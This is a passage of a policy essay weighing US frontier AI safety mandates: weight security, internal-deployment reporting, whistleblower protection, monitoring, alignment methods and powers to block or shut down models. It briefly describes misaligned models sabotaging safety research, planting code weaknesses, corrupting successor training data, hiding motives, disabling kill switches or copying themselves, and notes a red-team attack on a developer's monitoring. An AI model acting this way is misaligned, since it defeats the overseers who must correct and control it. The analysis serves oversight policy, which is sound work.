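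| Independent audits | Yes, if someone acts on the findings | The developer and the auditor it pays both gain from good news | Partly; some developers seldom use outside evaluators | Yes for compliance with the plan, not yet for its adequacy | Yes for compliance; adequacy audits risk false assurance |

### Security of model weights

Developers already have a good reason to guard their model weights, which are expensive to train and which a thief could get without paying for the training. Mitch and colleagues list this among the arguments against government intervention, and add that many developers have the money and expertise to protect themselves. In favor of intervention, they argue that a developer facing competition may see security as a delay, especially if it thinks its rivals are not investing in it. Former employees of leading developers have described a lax approach to security.

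Both arguments can be right, because the developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 10% chance of stealing a model this year, and better security would cut that to 4%. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and cause $20 billion of harm to other people. Better security is worth $120 million to the developer and $1.32 billion to society. Without a law, the developer would buy it for $100 million but not for $300 million. Developers are therefore likely to underinvest most in expensive defences against states, which Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry but no longer promises to build alone.

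Other pressures do little to close this gap. Customers cannot inspect a developer's security, and the victims of an attack might never learn that the attacker used a stolen model.

Writing the rule is harder. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of security standards, and they left detailed controls for later because the field is still changing. But a law can require penetration testing, in which an authorised team tries to break in. If the team copies the weights, the defences have failed, whatever standard they met, though a failed attempt does not prove that the defences would stop a better team.

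The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outline includes government penetration tests, so developers can't pick a lenient tester. Anthropic would start with tests that developers run themselves, including tests of their defenses against insiders. Developers would tell an agency what kinds of weakness they found and how much progress they had made in fixing them. Outside evaluators would need strong security too, since they may receive versions of a model without its safeguards.

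Requiring developers to protect model weights has two main drawbacks, slower research and a burden on smaller companies, so the requirement should be stricter when a theft could cause more harm. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, limits the duty to "unreleased model weights", presumably because weights that are already public don't need protection from theft. By the same reasoning, guarding a closed model achieves little once an equally capable one is free to download. For the most capable closed models, it seems justified to require developers to maintain and test a security programme, but not to prescribe a fixed list of controls.

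The government could also help without imposing requirements. Mitch and colleagues suggest that it share intelligence about attackers and let developers use government personnel vetting. This would help a developer that wants better security but lacks the means, but a $300 million defence would still not be worth buying for a developer that gains only $120 million from it.

### Models used inside the company

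A developer may use its best model for months before selling it, or never sell it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* focuses on models that do privileged work, such as conducting AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure. A misaligned model doing this work could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

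Outsiders bear much of this risk and cannot avoid it by declining to use the product. The developer has little commercial reason to tell them about it, because an unreleased model has no customers to ask questions, and a report could show rivals how the developer does its research.

California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter, and New York's law has a similar duty. Neither says in much detail what the summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* proposes four priorities that it considers valuable and not too burdensome:

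- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

These risk reports are easy to ask for but hard to verify. The paper concedes that a developer could understate the risk, but argues that it has little incentive to, since the report creates a written record that officials could later use against it. That is too optimistic if nobody outside the company ever sees the model. Outside access is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. xAI was not among them, which is an argument for making some access compulsory.

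According to the paper, most of the cost of reporting would probably come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its models, but the paper does not estimate the total. If a published report revealed that a developer had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own research. Sensitive details should therefore go to the regulator in confidence, with a summary for the public.

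The right interval between reports is uncertain. Anthropic proposes public risk reports at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones it sells. The paper proposes a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The shorter interval seems better for systems that developers keep retraining, provided a developer with nothing new to report can say so briefly.

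Some advocates want more than reports. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter to Senate leaders calling for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. Some developers already do some of this. Lehane writes that OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra, and Anthropic set aside 24 hours for similar tests of Claude Mythos Preview. A law could require developers to run such checks themselves. Requiring outside approval for every internal model would be much more disruptive, because these models change continually and researchers use them all day.

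### Whistleblowers

An engineer who reports that the company hid a failed safety test may lose a job and $2 million in unvested shares. If the report would prevent $100 million of expected harm to strangers, society gains far more than the engineer loses, but the engineer receives none of the gain. This is an externality inside the company. A conflict of interest makes it worse, because the managers who decide the engineer's future may be the ones who hid the test.

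Skilled engineers could negotiate protection from retaliation when they are hired, but they have little reason to use their bargaining power for the safety of strangers. A company's promise not to retaliate is also weak when the company decides what counts as retaliation.

A duty to protect whistleblowers is fairly easy to write. Anthropic proposes requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel, forbidding retaliation against people who report in good faith to the authorities, and banning contract terms that restrict such reports. OpenAI's blueprint would protect reports of severe risks and safety failures as well as violations of law. That breadth matters because many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

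Whistleblower protection is hard to enforce fully, because a company can fire someone and blame poor performance, and in a team of five it can often guess who made an anonymous report. Some reports will also be mistaken or reveal trade secrets, although protecting only reports made to the authorities reduces that risk. Even so, this is probably the easiest mandate to defend, because it prescribes no technology, places little burden on an honest company, and helps enforce the other duties. It is odd, then, that the summary of the FRONTIER Act leaves it out.

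### Monitoring models in use

Monitoring can detect a customer trying to misuse a model, or a model doing something its developer did not intend. Developers have some reason to watch for both, since either can embarrass them. But monitoring costs money, may slow the product, and creates records that a victim could use in court.

The monitoring duty that Lehane proposes would also make developers show that effective safeguards are in place, but it is hard to decide what counts as effective. Suppose a developer runs ten million sessions a day, of which ten involve serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. Staff must then review about 10,000 alerts a day to find nine real problems. At five minutes each, that is a full day's work for about 100 people. The developer could save most of the wages for this work by making the monitor less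 sensitive, without anyone outside the company noticing.

A useful rule would require tests of whether a developer's monitoring works, for example by staging incidents. Such tests are practical. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. His findings also suggest that a developer's own assurance is not enough.

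The law should let developers choose how to monitor their models. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not remain informative. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. A law that required developers to read this reasoning could keep them using a method that no longer worked.

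The main side effect of monitoring is a loss of privacy, because monitoring a released model means examining what customers do with it. This objection is much weaker for tests and internal research, where the users are the company's own staff. The models used there are also often the ones the company understands least, so a monitoring mandate should start with them. A mandate cannot cover copies of a model that people run on their own machines.

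### Choosing an alignment method

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* separates alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch specific violations. For example, training a model on a written set of principles is an alignment practice, while using a monitor to stop a model from opening a forbidden file is a safeguard.

The initial case for government involvement in alignment seems strong. Developers may invest too little in alignment because a misaligned model could harm people who have no dealings with them, and because rivals can copy successful research. Customers want models that follow instructions, but ordinary use seldom tests how a model behaves when it could escape its developer's control.

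A mandate for a particular method does not meet the criteria because nobody can yet say which method will keep working as models become more capable. Such a mandate could also do harm, because if five developers had to use the same method and it had a hidden flaw, all five would have dangerous models. Developers that choose their own methods will sometimes choose badly, but they are less likely to fail at the same time.

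A law can still require developers to describe their methods and publish the results of alignment tests. This is less risky than publishing safeguard details, because knowing how a developer trained a model generally doesn't reveal a specific way around its defences. Public funding would address underinvestment better than requiring a particular method.

### Ordinary product quality

A company that buys a coding assistant can try it on its own code, compare it with a rival and cancel the contract. If the assistant writes slow or clumsy programs, the buyer bears most of the loss and the developer loses the sale. The case for a frontier-safety mandate therefore fails the first criterion, even though a regulator could easily measure how fast the programs run.

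Some buyers cannot judge quality well. A parent may not know how a chatbot talks to a child, and a patient may not recognise bad medical advice. These problems are good reasons for consumer protection and medical regulation, which apply to small companies too, but they have little to do with whether a developer can train frontier models.

### The power to block a release

The hardest case is a power to stop a developer from releasing or using a model. The answers to the first three questions strongly support it. A catastrophe would harm outsiders, a developer under competitive pressure may go ahead anyway, and a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo the harm. But deciding when to use the power requires a judgment about risk that nobody can make precisely, and both blocking a safe model and allowing a dangerous one have serious consequences.

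Suppose that users and the developer together lose $50 million for every day a model is unavailable. A 45-day suspension then costs $2.25 billion. If an accident would cost $1 trillion, the suspension is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 0.225 percentage points. No assessor can reliably tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the suspension would cost more than it saved even if the accident were otherwise certain. Someone who thinks people have a right not to face a lethal risk would reject this arithmetic, but would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be to justify a suspension.

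The US government has already stopped models without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to stop offering two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A statute would therefore mainly define a power the government already has. Representative Ted Lieu makes a similar point in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), calling for "clear authority and process".

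#### Anthropic's options of June

Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers a menu. Under one option, an agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

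The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could make the agency go to court, bar it from relying on its own assessment of the risk, and require it to treat all developers alike.

The first three grounds are relatively easy to check, because an official can establish that a report is missing without estimating the chance of a pandemic. The fourth relies on an evaluator's estimate, so the agency needs less expertise. But if a finding of "significant risk" can take a product off the market, a developer has more reason to hire an evaluator who will not make that finding. Under the strictest version, an agency with secret intelligence about a planned attack could not act on it until an evaluator reached the same conclusion.

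#### The October draft and the FRONTIER Act

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is narrower. It would let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The thresholds are the same as in SB 53, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order blocking the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

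A judge helps protect a company from a government that wants to punish it for other reasons. Anthropic has faced this danger, since the administration also banned it from the Pentagon in February, as CNA reports. That makes its concern credible, but also gives it an interest in keeping the power weak.

Critics find the threshold too high, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* presents the draft as lax. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, but the draft concerns future risk, and the government could act before anyone died. The word "imminent" may be the bigger obstacle to acting in time. A model that helps people design pathogens may cause no harm until someone has spent a year in a laboratory, and by then a court order might come too late.

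The FRONTIER Act uses similar damage figures but reverses the procedure. According to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

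The choice between the two depends on whether it is worse to delay a needed restriction or to impose an unneeded one. If the danger is real, the harm may occur during a week spent persuading a judge. If it is not, the developer and its users could lose $2.25 billion before a provisional order expires. One of Anthropic's June options would have let restrictions start at once but lapse unless a court upheld them. That seems better than either bill for true emergencies, provided the court has only days to decide.

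The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way the federal government could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government cited export law instead, it might argue that this limit did not apply. Anthropic's proposed ban on suspensions by other agencies is broader and would be harder to avoid.

#### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

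The advantage is that the government learns about every major model without having to decide whether it can be released. A mistaken evaluation would do limited damage, and developers would have less reason to lobby the evaluators. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, supports the idea because a civilian agency that works mostly without classified material is less likely to become a licensing authority. The findings could also strengthen liability, since a developer that ignored a published federal warning would struggle to claim it had been careful.

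The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique with the same title, argues that CAISI's capacity limits how far the requirement can be enforced. If developers submitted five models at once and CAISI could finish only two evaluations within the deadline, three could go untested. The critique also questions OpenAI's plan for a new market of private assessors for other reviews, arguing that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent.

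In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz considers what would happen if a result came back "flashing red". He expects the government to step in whether or not it has specific authority, and the major developers to comply without a formal order. That may be reassuring about safety, but it weakens the claim that the plan avoids a veto, because the government would have an informal one with no published grounds, time limit or appeal.

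#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend a risky account or shut the system down. It would also create a power to order a company to stop a model. The rules could call for milder steps too, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

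The duty does well on the five questions. A company might skimp on an emergency system that it hopes never to use, but an inspector can make the company run a drill. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* objects that a clever model may resist by hiding its motives, disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere. That is a good reason to keep the switch where the model can't access it and to test it often, though no switch works on copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

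The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the second part of the bill as a power over any system judged capable of catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. Poor test results alone would not be enough to stop a model. The text is broader in another way, because a covered incident includes a model pursuing a goal that nobody intended, even if nobody gets hurt.

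The best argument for this design is that responding to an event is easier than predicting one, but the response may come too late to prevent the first catastrophe. The Next Web's main worry is that the sitting administration would decide when to use the power. The company would have 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

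TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that shutting down a model could disrupt businesses that depend on it. A hospital that uses the model to schedule operations could lose the service without warning. The bill would require officials to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but an emergency order might leave little time for either.

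#### What passes today

A rule that keeps a model off the market until the developer completes a required evaluation is defensible now, as long as the government also has a deadline. Officials can check whether the developer has complied without having to measure the chance of disaster. A short-term emergency power with quick court review is harder to justify, but it compares well with the improvised use of export controls. Requiring approval for every release does not yet meet the criteria, because the state would have to judge adequacy before there is an agreed way to do so, and each month of delay could cost more than all the other duties combined.

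### Where the positions differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors now agree that the law should require many safety practices, and they differ mostly on who may overrule a developer.

| Position | What the law should require | Who could stop a model | Question behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, weight security, whistleblower protection, monitoring, federal evaluation | The developer, after hearing the evaluator | Can officials judge risk well enough to justify a veto? |
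| Anthropic | Much the same, but with outside evaluators reviewing the risk assessment | In the October draft, a judge at Commerce's request | Would the costs of an abused power exceed its benefits? |
| FRONTIER Act's sponsors | Frameworks, incident reports and compliance audits; adequacy reviews for the very largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Can licensed outsiders judge adequacy now? |
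| Defenders of voluntary rules | Little beyond existing law | The developer, subject to existing powers | Are public promises enough, and how large is the danger? |

OpenAI's position changed between July and September. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urged states to limit themselves to frameworks, incident reports and audits, and warned of "policy creep". By September he wanted mandatory monitoring and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He did not say who would enforce those standards. If the government enforced them, OpenAI would be close to accepting the kind of power that its June blueprint withheld from CAISI.

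Defenders of voluntary rules disagree about why a mandate is unnecessary. The Cato Institute thinks public promises, auditors and courts might achieve much of what a mandate would. Better evidence about whether courts would enforce the White House Accord could change that judgment. President Trump disputes the danger itself and, according to Truthout, has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, so evidence about enforcement would not change his view.

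The coalition behind ARI's letter wants the government to set binding safety standards because it does not trust companies, which have a conflict of interest, to write their own rules. This position leaves open which standards officials could write today. In September, senators considered a less specific approach, a duty of care requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking such steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would also have let the government block models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the negotiations had stalled.

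A duty of care resembles the negligence rule, except that officials could ask questions before anyone got hurt. It would stay suitable as the technology changes, since what is reasonable would change too. But if "reasonable" came to mean whatever most developers do, the duty would add little protection against risks that they all neglect.

People who want to delay mandates until audits improve assume that the science of evaluation will catch up with the models. Purser told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, waiting could make compliance harder to check, and a modest requirement today might secure access and records that evaluators will need later. If she is wrong, a mandate written now could lock in methods that better ones would otherwise soon replace. This is a reason to require access and record-keeping early but leave the choice of methods open.

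The positions also differ on when a federal law should override state laws. OpenAI would have a comprehensive federal law override state rules on the same frontier risks. In June Anthropic set a stricter condition, that the federal law match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Its October draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's earlier view that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Whether it does depends on how strong the draft is. Anthropic's June framework listed several ways to block a model but did not insist on any, so the company can say that the draft meets its condition, though a state that lost its audit law might disagree.
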